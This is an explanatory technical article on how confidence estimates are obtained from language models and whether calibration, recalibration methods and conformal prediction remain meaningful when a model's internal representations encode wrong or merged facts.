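# Can a Model's Confidence Be Trusted When Its Internal Representations Are Unreliable?

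## What is a confidence estimate, and how is one obtained from a language model?

A language model is a program that continues text. When it answers a question, a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. A confidence estimate is a number from 0 to 1 meant to give the chance that a particular answer is correct. People who build systems on language models use these estimates to decide whether to accept an answer, check it, or pass the question to a human expert.

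A confidence estimate usually comes from the model itself, so whatever makes an answer wrong may also make the model confident in it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of where Barack Obama was born as a running example. The right answer is Honolulu, but Obama's name appears next to "Chicago" in a great deal of text, and a model trained on that text may answer "Chicago". If the model then reports 90% confidence, the same strong link between Obama and Chicago may have produced both the answer and the 90%. In that case, it is unclear why the 90% should count as evidence that the answer is right.

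### From question to answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations, or hidden states. They form a pattern called an internal representation, which encodes the input and whatever the model has computed from it so far. The model learns to form these patterns during training.

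Following earlier work on how models retrieve facts, Cheang and colleagues describe recall in three steps. Given a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", early layers add information about Obama to the representation at his name. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. The upper layers then extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt, which should be Honolulu.

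Some questions require an intermediate step. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model, Claude. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is, it first activates internal features for Texas, then combines them with the separate fact that the capital of Texas is Austin.

After its final layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one, either the most likely or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When tokens are drawn at random, the same question can get different answers. Models that write out their reasoning before answering work the same way, so their earlier sentences become part of the input for later ones.

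### Four sources of confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence estimate. Suppose a model gives "Honolulu" a probability of 0.62 and "Chicago" 0.25 (these figures, like the others for this question, are invented). If the program picks "Honolulu", the confidence estimate is 0.62. This works well when a single token determines the answer. For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the highest probability among the options as the estimate.

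Longer answers need a rule for combining tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.66. Researchers therefore often correct for length, for example by taking the geometric mean, which stays at 0.9 here. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists single-token, whole-sequence and length-normalised versions, all called token confidence.

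An answer's probability is also split among its possible wordings. The model could write "Honolulu", "It's Honolulu" or "He was born in Honolulu", and a claim with many paraphrases can have a low probability in each of them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities express uncertainty about how to word a claim, while a user wants to know how likely the claim itself is to be true.

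One way around this is to ask the model whether its own answer is true, a method that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) call P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first proposes an answer, such as "Honolulu". A second prompt then repeats the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability the model gives to "True" is used as its confidence. Neither P(True) nor the plain token probability requires correctness labels, which are records of whether the model's past answers were right.

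Output consistency is another way to handle the wording problem. The researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with random sampling turned on, and counts the answers by meaning. If seven answers mean Honolulu and three mean Chicago, the confidence in Honolulu is 0.7. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate confidence this way in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. To decide which answers mean the same thing, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second, strong language model to reduce each answer to a short standard form.

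The share of matching answers then approximates the total probability of every text that means "Honolulu", which would be hard to calculate by adding up the probability of each phrasing. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14. The method uses only the spread of the outputs, so it needs no labels showing which answers are correct.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either a number such as "73%" or a phrase such as "almost certain", which a researcher then maps to a number. It is less obvious what stated confidence is based on, because the model generates it token by token, just as it generates the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) borrows two rival accounts from the neuroscience of decisions. On a first-order account, stated confidence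 just reports the strength of the signal that produced the answer, in effect the token probabilities. On a second-order account, the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question, using partly independent signals.

In the Chicago case, if the first-order account holds, a strong tendency to answer "Chicago" must produce a high confidence estimate, because the estimate depends on nothing else. With a second-order evaluation, the model could still catch the mistake after writing it.

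Prompting a model to state its confidence requires no labeled data, but training it to give better estimates usually does. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state a confidence after each of its answers to arithmetic questions. The target confidence was GPT-3's measured accuracy on that type of question, and measuring accuracy requires the correct answers.

A probe bypasses the output and reads the activations. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, define probes as small classifiers trained on the frozen activations of a larger model, "frozen" meaning that the larger model itself stays as it is. To build one, a researcher collects questions with known answers, runs the model on each and saves the activations at a chosen layer and position as a list of numbers h. Each answer gets a label, 1 if it was right and 0 if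 it was wrong. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

c = σ(w · h + b)

comes as close as possible to the labels. Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is the confidence. For the Obama question, the model runs as usual and the formula converts its activations into a number. Correctness labels are indispensable for the fitting, since without them the weights have no target.

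Where a probe reads also determines what its number is about. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output, which they call P(IK) for "I know", to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers per question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked as known and 10 marked as unknown. (They adjusted the whole model along with the new output, so P(IK) is a close relative of a probe on frozen activations rather than an example of one.)

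An estimate like this measures the model's chance of answering the question correctly, which Yang and colleagues distinguish from confidence in a particular response. Suppose the correct answer is "Honolulu", and a model gives it in seven runs out of ten and answers "Chicago" in the other three. Its confidence on the question should be 0.7, but its confidence in the response "Chicago" should ideally be 0.

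The sources also differ in their practical demands. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes these demands in terms of access and cost. The table includes both, along with the need for labels.

| Source | Access required | Running cost | Correctness labels for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | One run | None |
| Output consistency | Text only | One run per sample | None |
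| Stated confidence | Text only | One run | None for prompting; usual for training |
| Probe | Hidden states | About one run | Required |

The label-free sources can come to need labels if their scores are adjusted later. A developer may find, on a calibration set of labelled questions, that answers with a raw confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, and so report 0.7 instead. Yang and colleagues adjust stated confidence and P(True) this way with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed accuracy. They note that the adjustment makes both methods depend on training labels.

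### Four ways a representation can be unreliable

All four sources depend on the same activations. A probe reads them directly, while the other three use what the model produces from them. The effect of a faulty representation on confidence depends on the kind of fault.

A model may have no relevant information stored for a prompt such as "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", an example from Cheang and colleagues. It still has to continue the text, and it may write "Portland". This can happen even when the name is familiar. Anthropic describes a circuit in Claude that makes it decline to answer by default, and features for "known entities" that switch this circuit off. A familiar name can activate those features when Claude has no other information about the person, and Claude then makes up an answer.

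*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" only for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they can change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may name the correct protein variant on one run and a similar, incorrect one on the next.

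A wrong link is a stored association that is false or does not fit the question, such as the false association of Obama's birthplace with Chicago. The model may answer "Chicago" on every run, with a high token probability and a high stated confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model can detect when it is uncertain without being able to detect when it is wrong. A strong wrong link may produce none of the uncertainty that often lets a confidence estimate detect a missing fact.

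A representation can also encode two different cases alike. "Chicago" is the right completion for a sentence about the city where Obama taught law, but the wrong one for a sentence about the city where he was born. Cheang and colleagues argue that a right completion and a wrong one can draw on the same stored association between a person and a city, so their activations look much the same. This limits any readout, meaning any rule that turns a representation into a confidence estimate, because a readout must give the same estimate to two cases with identical activations.

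Wrong links and look-alike cases often occur together, but they are separate faults. A model with a wrong link might still have a weak competing signal for Honolulu, which a probe could learn to detect. And two obscure people might share one blurred representation without any wrong link, so the model's guess happens to be right for one and wrong for the other.

Finally, the model's stored facts may be correct while its intermediate steps are corrupted. Anthropic's researchers caused this deliberately by replacing the Texas features inside Claude with California features during the Dallas question. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The last step was correct, since Sacramento is the capital of California, but it started from the wrong state.

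In ordinary use, the damage comes from a bad input, such as a web page in the prompt that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, or from a mistake in the model's earlier reasoning. Lin and colleagues stress the danger for agents, which are models that plan and use tools over many steps. Each step builds on the agent's previous outputs, so an early error can carry through all the later steps, even though a later step may look reasonable given what came before it.

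### Calibration and discrimination

Whether confidence is "worth anything" is really two questions. Imagine a forecaster who answers a hundred questions, says "60%" after every answer, and turns out to be right on sixty of them. The forecaster's confidence matches the record exactly. This is calibration: of the answers given 60%, about 60% are correct, and likewise for every other level of confidence in use. In symbols, for each confidence value p,

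P(correct | confidence = p) = p

But the forecaster's confidence can't be used to find the forty mistakes, because every answer gets the same number. The forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues use the same constant 0.6 to show that confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination.

A second forecaster can discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, for example by saying 52% after every right answer and 51% after every wrong one. Sarfati and colleagues explain that discrimination depends only on the order of the numbers, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it. The usual scores are expected calibration error (ECE) for calibration and AUROC for discrimination.

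A third forecaster might say 90% on fifty of the questions, getting forty-five right, and 30% on the other fifty, getting fifteen right. This forecaster also gets sixty right in total and is perfectly calibrated, but now a user with limited time knows which half to check first. Five of the answers given 90% are still wrong.

Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers and depends on which questions are in the set, so a single answer can't confirm or refute it. A perfectly calibrated model can give "Chicago" a confidence of 0.9, as long as about nine in ten of the answers it gives that confidence are correct. Someone who asked only about Obama can't tell from the model's calibration whether "Chicago" is one of the correct ones.

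## Can confidence be calibrated when the representation behind it is wrong?

Confidence can be calibrated even when the representation behind it is wrong, for example when a model has linked Obama's birth to the wrong city. Calibration requires only that each confidence value match the share of correct answers among the answers that receive it. A bad representation instead harms discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, because both receive the same confidence.

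### Averages are always calibrated

Let Z be the model's internal representation when it answers a question, and let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The questions come from a fixed population, say everything a company's customers ask in a year. Now define a readout that takes all the answers sharing a representation and returns the fraction that are correct:

g(Z) = E[C | Z]

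The right-hand side is the expected value of C given Z. Because C is always 0 or 1, this expected value is also the probability that an answer with this representation is correct.

To see that g is calibrated, collect every answer with a confidence of 0.8. These answers may come from many different representations, but each of those representations has exactly 80% of its answers correct, since that is how g arrived at 0.8. Pooling groups that are each 80% correct gives a larger group that is also 80% correct. The law of total expectation, which allows an average to be worked out within groups first and then across them, turns this into a one-line proof:

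E[C | g(Z)] = E[ E[C | Z] | g(Z) ] = E[ g(Z) | g(Z) ] = g(Z)

The first equality comes from grouping the answers with a given confidence by their representation. The second replaces E[C | Z] with g(Z), by definition. The last holds because the average of a constant is that constant.

This holds whatever Z encodes. Z could be a faithful record of what the model has read, a confused mix of several people's biographies, or a random number unrelated to the question. If Z is a random number, the answers at each value of Z have the same accuracy as the whole population, so g assigns that accuracy to every answer as its confidence and is still perfectly calibrated.

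Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, show that a forecast is perfectly calibrated if and only if it equals the expected outcome given some function of the input. For a calibrated forecast, that function can be the forecast itself. If the function keeps the whole input, each case gets its true probability, and if it ignores the input, every case gets the overall average. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated and differ only in how finely they group the cases.

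The proof requires that the averages be known and that they describe the same population of questions the model receives in use, since a change in the mix can stop confidence from matching accuracy. Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody knows the averages exactly, so perfect calibration is out of reach in practice and developers must estimate them from a calibration set. For example, an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 labelled answers has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

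A real hidden state consists of thousands of numbers and almost never occurs twice, so there are no repeated cases to average. Developers therefore use coarser groups, for example by sorting answers into ten bins by a probe's score and reporting the accuracy of each bin. The proof still holds with the bin in place of Z. Gupta and colleagues prove that a method can guarantee approximate calibration on every possible population only if its scores sort the inputs into a countable number of groups, as binning does. Methods that pass raw scores through a smooth formula, such as temperature scaling, have no such guarantee, though they may do well on particular data.

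### What a bad representation costs

The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and C, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. A confidence of 0.7 gives a squared difference of 0.09 if the answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong.

The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

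Here p is a confidence value, a(p) is the accuracy of the answers that receive it, and ā is the accuracy over all answers. Calibration error is the average of (p − a(p))². Resolution is the average of (a(p) − ā)², which is larger when accuracy differs more between confidence values. Base uncertainty is ā(1 − ā), which depends on the questions and answers but not on the confidence. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) gives a more general form of this split, calling the parts miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The general form holds for any proper scoring rule, which is a score where reporting the true probability gives the best expected result.

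Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, getting 800 right by recalling the correct fact and 200 wrong by false association, and both kinds of recall leave it in the same internal state. The readout E[C | Z] then gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. This matches the model's accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. Its resolution is also zero because every answer gets the same confidence, so its Brier score equals the base uncertainty, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. How far real models encode right and wrong recall alike is a question for experiments.

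A somewhat better representation might let the model sort the questions into two halves, one with 95% accuracy and the other with 65%. Each half's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy by 0.15, so the resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the Brier score falls to 0.1375. A representation that fully separates true recall from false association lets the model assign a confidence of 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one.

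| What the representation separates | Confidence values | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Two halves | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.73 |
| Right from wrong | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

The model gives the same 1,000 answers in every row, and the calibration is perfect in every row.

No readout can make up for the missing information. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) writes the Brier score as calibration error plus "refinement", which equals base uncertainty minus resolution. It shows that refinement is the lowest score possible for a given sorting of cases into groups, and that forecasting each group's average achieves it. So no readout can score below 0.16 in the top row of the table. Giving every answer 0.9 instead of 0.8 would score 0.17, because it adds a calibration error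 of 0.1² = 0.01. The paper's result also holds for every other proper scoring rule, so the readout E[C | Z] gets the best score its representation allows under any of them.

The loss matters to anyone who acts on the confidence scores. Suppose checking an answer costs $1 and always fixes a mistake, while accepting a wrong answer costs $10. If all 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.8, accepting one costs $2 on average, so the user should check them all, for $1,000. If half have a confidence of 0.95 and half 0.65, the user should accept the first half and check the second. The 25 mistakes that get through cost $250 and the 500 checks cost $500, or $750 in total. If confidence fully separates right answers from wrong ones, the user checks only the 200 wrong answers, for $200.

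Calibration still has some value for this user. Foster and Hart prove that, for any decision with bounded gains and losses, a suitably matched calibration error equals the user's regret, which is how much better the user could have done by responding differently to some of the confidence values. With perfect calibration the regret is zero, so the user who checked everything made the best possible use of confidence values that carried very little information.

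Improving calibration can make forecasts worse. Resin re-examined an experiment that used histogram binning to adjust the probabilities of seven image classifiers, treating each class separately and not rescaling the results to sum to one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this cut the average calibration error to about a seventh. But the average Brier score more than doubled, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0%. On the harder CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Binning had merged distinct probabilities, and the loss of discrimination far outweighed the gain in calibration. Isotonic regression, another recalibration method, avoided most of the damage.

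### Grouping loss

In the 800/200 example, one confidence value covers answers with very different chances of being correct. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) calls this problem "grouping loss" and gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns everyone in a group a 0.6 probability of having cancer. In the group as a whole, 60% have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one subgroup and only 20% in another.

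They divide a forecast's expected loss differently from the Brier split above:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Irreducible loss comes from randomness that would remain even if one knew everything about the input. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same confidence, averaged over all cases. If the two cancer subgroups are equal in size, each subgroup's true probability is 0.4 away from the reported 0.6, so the variance is 0.16. In the 800/200 example, each answer is either right or wrong, so its true probability is 1 or 0. The irreducible loss is therefore zero, and the whole Brier score of 0.16 is grouping loss.

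Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes the true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take cases with similar confidence, use a decision tree to split them into regions based on the activations in a network's second-to-last layer, and compare the regions on held-out cases. If the confidence is 0.7 and the model is correct 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another of equal size, the grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. The estimate is only a lower bound because it misses variation within regions. They also correct for small samples and for the width of the confidence bins, which would otherwise inflate the estimate.

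They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but a substantial amount in most of the networks on a variant made up of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. Recalibrating the confidence did not remove it. At each confidence level, one recalibrated network's confidence matched its average accuracy, but the network was strongly overconfident for some kinds of image and underconfident for others. They found the same pattern in BART, a language model trained to recognise five topics of online questions. Grouping loss appeared on five topics that were not in its training, but they found no evidence of it on the five that were.

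This method finds differences that are present in the network's activations but not reflected in its confidence, which a better readout could use. The method cannot find differences that the activations have lost, because no decision tree can separate two cases with identical activations. For the ideal readout E[C | Z], the estimate would be zero however bad Z was, since accuracy in every region defined by Z would match the stated confidence. A low estimate of grouping loss therefore suggests that the readout is good, but it doesn't show whether the representation has merged right answers with wrong ones.

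### Calibration without any knowledge

The constant forecast of 0.8 requires someone to know the model's overall accuracy, and it works only while that accuracy holds steady. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) use game theory to prove that a forecaster can be calibrated without this knowledge. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature. Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes, such as rainy and dry days, and the forecaster tries to match stated probabilities to observed frequencies. Nature can prevent a match if the forecaster may not randomise, but a forecaster who may randomise can bring the probabilities and frequencies as close together as desired, whatever sequence Nature chooses.

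*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that a predictable forecaster loses because an opponent who knows the forecast in advance can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. The opponent can't do this if neither side knows the other's choice in advance and the forecaster picks at random, for instance between 30% and 60%.

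Foster and Vohra's 2011 retrospective, *Calibration*, gives a short proof that a forecaster can keep calibration error small without knowing Nature's strategy for choosing when it rains. The forecaster must choose from a fixed list of probabilities, 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and loses points equal to the calibration error. Suppose first that Nature must announce its strategy, including any randomisation. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest value on the list. Over a long enough run, the frequency of rain after each forecast stays close to that forecast, so the error is small. By the minimax theorem for two-player games, neither side gains from hearing the other's randomised strategy first. So the forecaster must also have a randomised strategy that keeps the error just as small without the announcement.

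This forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology, but the run must be long, the forecaster must be able to randomise before Nature can respond, and it must learn the outcome after each round. A language model system that received a grade after every answer could use such a procedure to become calibrated in the long run without examining any activations. The theorem gives no guarantee for a model that never learns whether its answers were right.

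The theorem also doesn't show that an ignorant forecaster is as useful as an informed one. If rainy and dry days alternate forever, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, and so is a forecast of 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. The constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, while the other has a perfect score of 0.

Stricter calibration tests catch some ignorant forecasters but not all. Checking even-numbered and odd-numbered days separately, for example, would expose a constant 50% forecast for an event that happens every other day. But the retrospective describes a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecasting scheme can stay calibrated under any countable list of such checks, including every check a computer program could carry out. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster, or a language model, has a sound picture of the world.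 Foster and Hart locate expertise in how a forecaster sorts cases into groups, which refinement measures.

### Why next-word prediction can produce calibrated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation, which these results lack, for why a base model would be calibrated without anyone fitting its confidence. A base model has been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further to follow instructions or earn rewards. They sample 50 answers to each question and use the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. The model is "semantically calibrated" if, for example, the most common meaning is correct on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

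Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that, on a set of questions with two possible answers, a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss on these answers is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to about 0.673. The model can make this improvement without learning any new facts, by giving 60% whenever it would have given 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that such an easy improvement is unlikely to remain after pretraining. Correct answers in the training text provide the same kind of training signal that correctness labels provide for a probe.

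They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, and that these adjustments are easy to learn when the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. The model has to lower the probability of every phrasing of "Honolulu" from the first token onwards, so it needs some early indication of how likely it is to give that answer.

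The theory therefore applies to a base model trained with cross-entropy loss, on questions similar to its training text, when the model can anticipate its own answers. More than 650 experiments largely fit these conditions. They tested models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones, and accuracy had no visible relation to calibration error. One would expect this if calibration depends on matching confidence to whatever information the model has, however poor.

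Calibration often failed when the conditions weren't met. Models trained further to follow instructions were typically overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of one model, the version trained on example answers with cross-entropy loss stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one then trained on preferences between answers did not. Base models that wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but led by only a modest share of the samples. A model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation, so the proposed mechanism doesn't apply.

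False associations can also fall outside the theory's conditions. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions based on common misconceptions, because its questions do not resemble the training text in the way the theory requires.

### Why a calibrated model must sometimes state falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration can itself force a model to produce false statements. They use "calibration" in a different sense from the one above. Their model generates text without a prompt, and it is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in natural text.

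The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. No rule lets a model infer such a fact if it isn't in the training data. Suppose 20% of the facts in the training data appear exactly once. The Good-Turing statistical estimate then implies that about 20% of the facts in new text will be missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements outside its training data. Almost all of that 20% goes to false statements, because the model cannot distinguish them from true ones and there are vastly more plausible false statements than true ones.

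For the simplest case, the bound reads as follows, and it holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

false-statement rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007, and the term before it is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts. So in the 20% example, a perfectly calibrated model would generate falsehoods at least 19% of the time when making statements of this kind.

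The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document is an independent sample from an unchanging world and contains at most one arbitrary fact, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier, so the proof shows that falsehoods would appear even with ideal data. The assumption that the facts are arbitrary limits the result much more. Kalai and Vempala stress that they find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training data.

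A model can also escape the bound by giving up this form of calibration. A program that repeats only statements from its training data, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would state no falsehoods. It would also be badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it would give no probability to facts it hadn't seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes such errors as inevitable only for base models. It argues, much as Nakkiran and colleagues do, that pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by rescaling some of its probabilities. Later training can make calibration worse. Both papers reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

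Under the theorem, the falsehoods a calibrated model must produce are spread over a huge number of possible statements, so each one has a very low probability. If the model is asked repeatedly about the same unknown lunch, it should give many different answers, so its output consistency would be low. Obama's birthplace, by contrast, appears in a great many documents, so the theorem gives no reason for a calibrated model to get it wrong.

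## Must the right answer be known when the model is being used?

Nobody needs to know the right answer while the model is in use, but a developer needs right answers beforehand to fit the confidence estimate and then test it.

Suppose a company has 2,000 past customer questions with known answers. To fit a confidence rule, a developer runs the model on 1,000 of them, labels each answer right or wrong, and chooses a rule f that turns the model's raw score s into a confidence f(s). To test the rule, the developer applies it to the other 1,000 questions and checks, for instance, whether about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right. When a customer later asks a new question, the model answers and the program computes f(s) from the raw score alone, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

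The test result carries over to new customers only if their questions resemble those in the calibration set. The usual assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new questions is equally likely, as when all of them are drawn at random from one population. Calibration can hold under a weaker condition, in which the topics change but answers given a confidence of 0.8 are still right 80% of the time. But checking this requires labels for the new questions, and *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) notes that networks calibrated on one kind of data are generally not calibrated on another.

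The rule for adjusting confidence should be tested on questions that weren't used to fit it, because a flexible rule can fit the calibration labels by chance. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared several ways of adjusting the confidence of image and document classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling had about 10,000 adjustable numbers and only 5,000 labelled images to fit them on. For one network, it raised the ECE on new images from 16.5% to 25.5%, while temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable number, cut it to 1.3%.

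### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling applies when a model chooses among fixed options. Each option k has a logit zₖ, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The method divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, and takes the highest resulting probability as the confidence:

confidence = maxₖ [ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) ]

A temperature T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the calibration set. The model's answer stays the same because dividing every logit by T doesn't change which one is largest.

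Platt scaling starts from a single raw score z:

confidence = σ(a·z + b)

Here σ is the same squeezing function as in a probe, and the developer fits a and b to the correctness labels. Platt scaling is in effect a probe that takes one number as input instead of thousands. If z is the logit of a raw confidence, then a = 0.4 and b = 0 turn 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.99 into 0.86. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) finds that models adjusted by Platt or temperature scaling are less well calibrated than reported.

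Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula, only that a higher raw score should never get a lower confidence. With yᵢ = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it finds the never-decreasing f that minimises

Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The fitted function f is a series of steps. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that isotonic regression learns the edges of the steps from the data, whereas in ordinary binning the developer sets them. Suppose 65 of 100 answers with a raw score of 0.7 are right, but only 55 of 100 answers with a raw score of 0.8 are. Because f can't decrease as the raw score rises, it gives both groups their combined accuracy of 60%.

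When a is positive, Platt scaling is strictly increasing. A higher raw score always gets a higher confidence, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change. A user who accepts the most confident 70% of answers accepts the same answers as before, including the wrong ones. Isotonic regression can create ties, as in the example, but it never ranks a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception. With two options, it doesn't change how questions rank by confidence, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes, but with three or more it can. For example, if one question's options have probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another's have 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 changes the top probabilities to 0.46 and 0.51, which reverses the order.

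Temperature scaling usually has little effect on how well a model's confidence ranks its answers. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) applied it to three networks trained on CIFAR-100. It improved the networks' calibration but hardly narrowed the gap between their ranking and a perfect one. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most. A better ranking requires more information about each question, which could also come from a readout trained on the hidden states.

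Researchers disagree about binning. Gupta and colleagues recommend ending any calibration method with some form of it, because of its guarantee. Rabanser and Papernot advise against using it to decide which answers to accept, since all the answers in a bin get the same confidence and the choice among them becomes random. A developer could get most of both benefits by reporting the bin's accuracy as the confidence and using the raw score to break ties.

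### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure. For each of n calibration questions, the developer computes a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. For an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

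k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

When the model is being used, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. For the Obama question, the set would contain both Honolulu, with a probability of 0.62, and Chicago, with a probability of 0.25.

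The coverage guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper bound requires that no scores tie. The lower bound follows from exchangeability. The right answer to the new question has a score too, although nobody knows which answer it is. Ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. So it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the right answer is in the set.

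This argument works for any score, even random numbers. With four options and random scores, the set would include each option 90% of the time, so it would contain 3.6 options on average, too many to be useful. As with calibration, a bad representation therefore leaves the guarantee intact but makes it less useful.

For open-ended questions, the developer has to build the set from answers the model has produced, say in ten runs. If the right answer is among them on only 80% of questions, no threshold can give 90% coverage. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) proves a guarantee only for questions where the right answer is among the sampled answers. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), which scores answers from the model's internal representations, keeps questions with no right answer among the samples in the calibration set, because dropping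 them would make that set unlike the questions the model gets in use.

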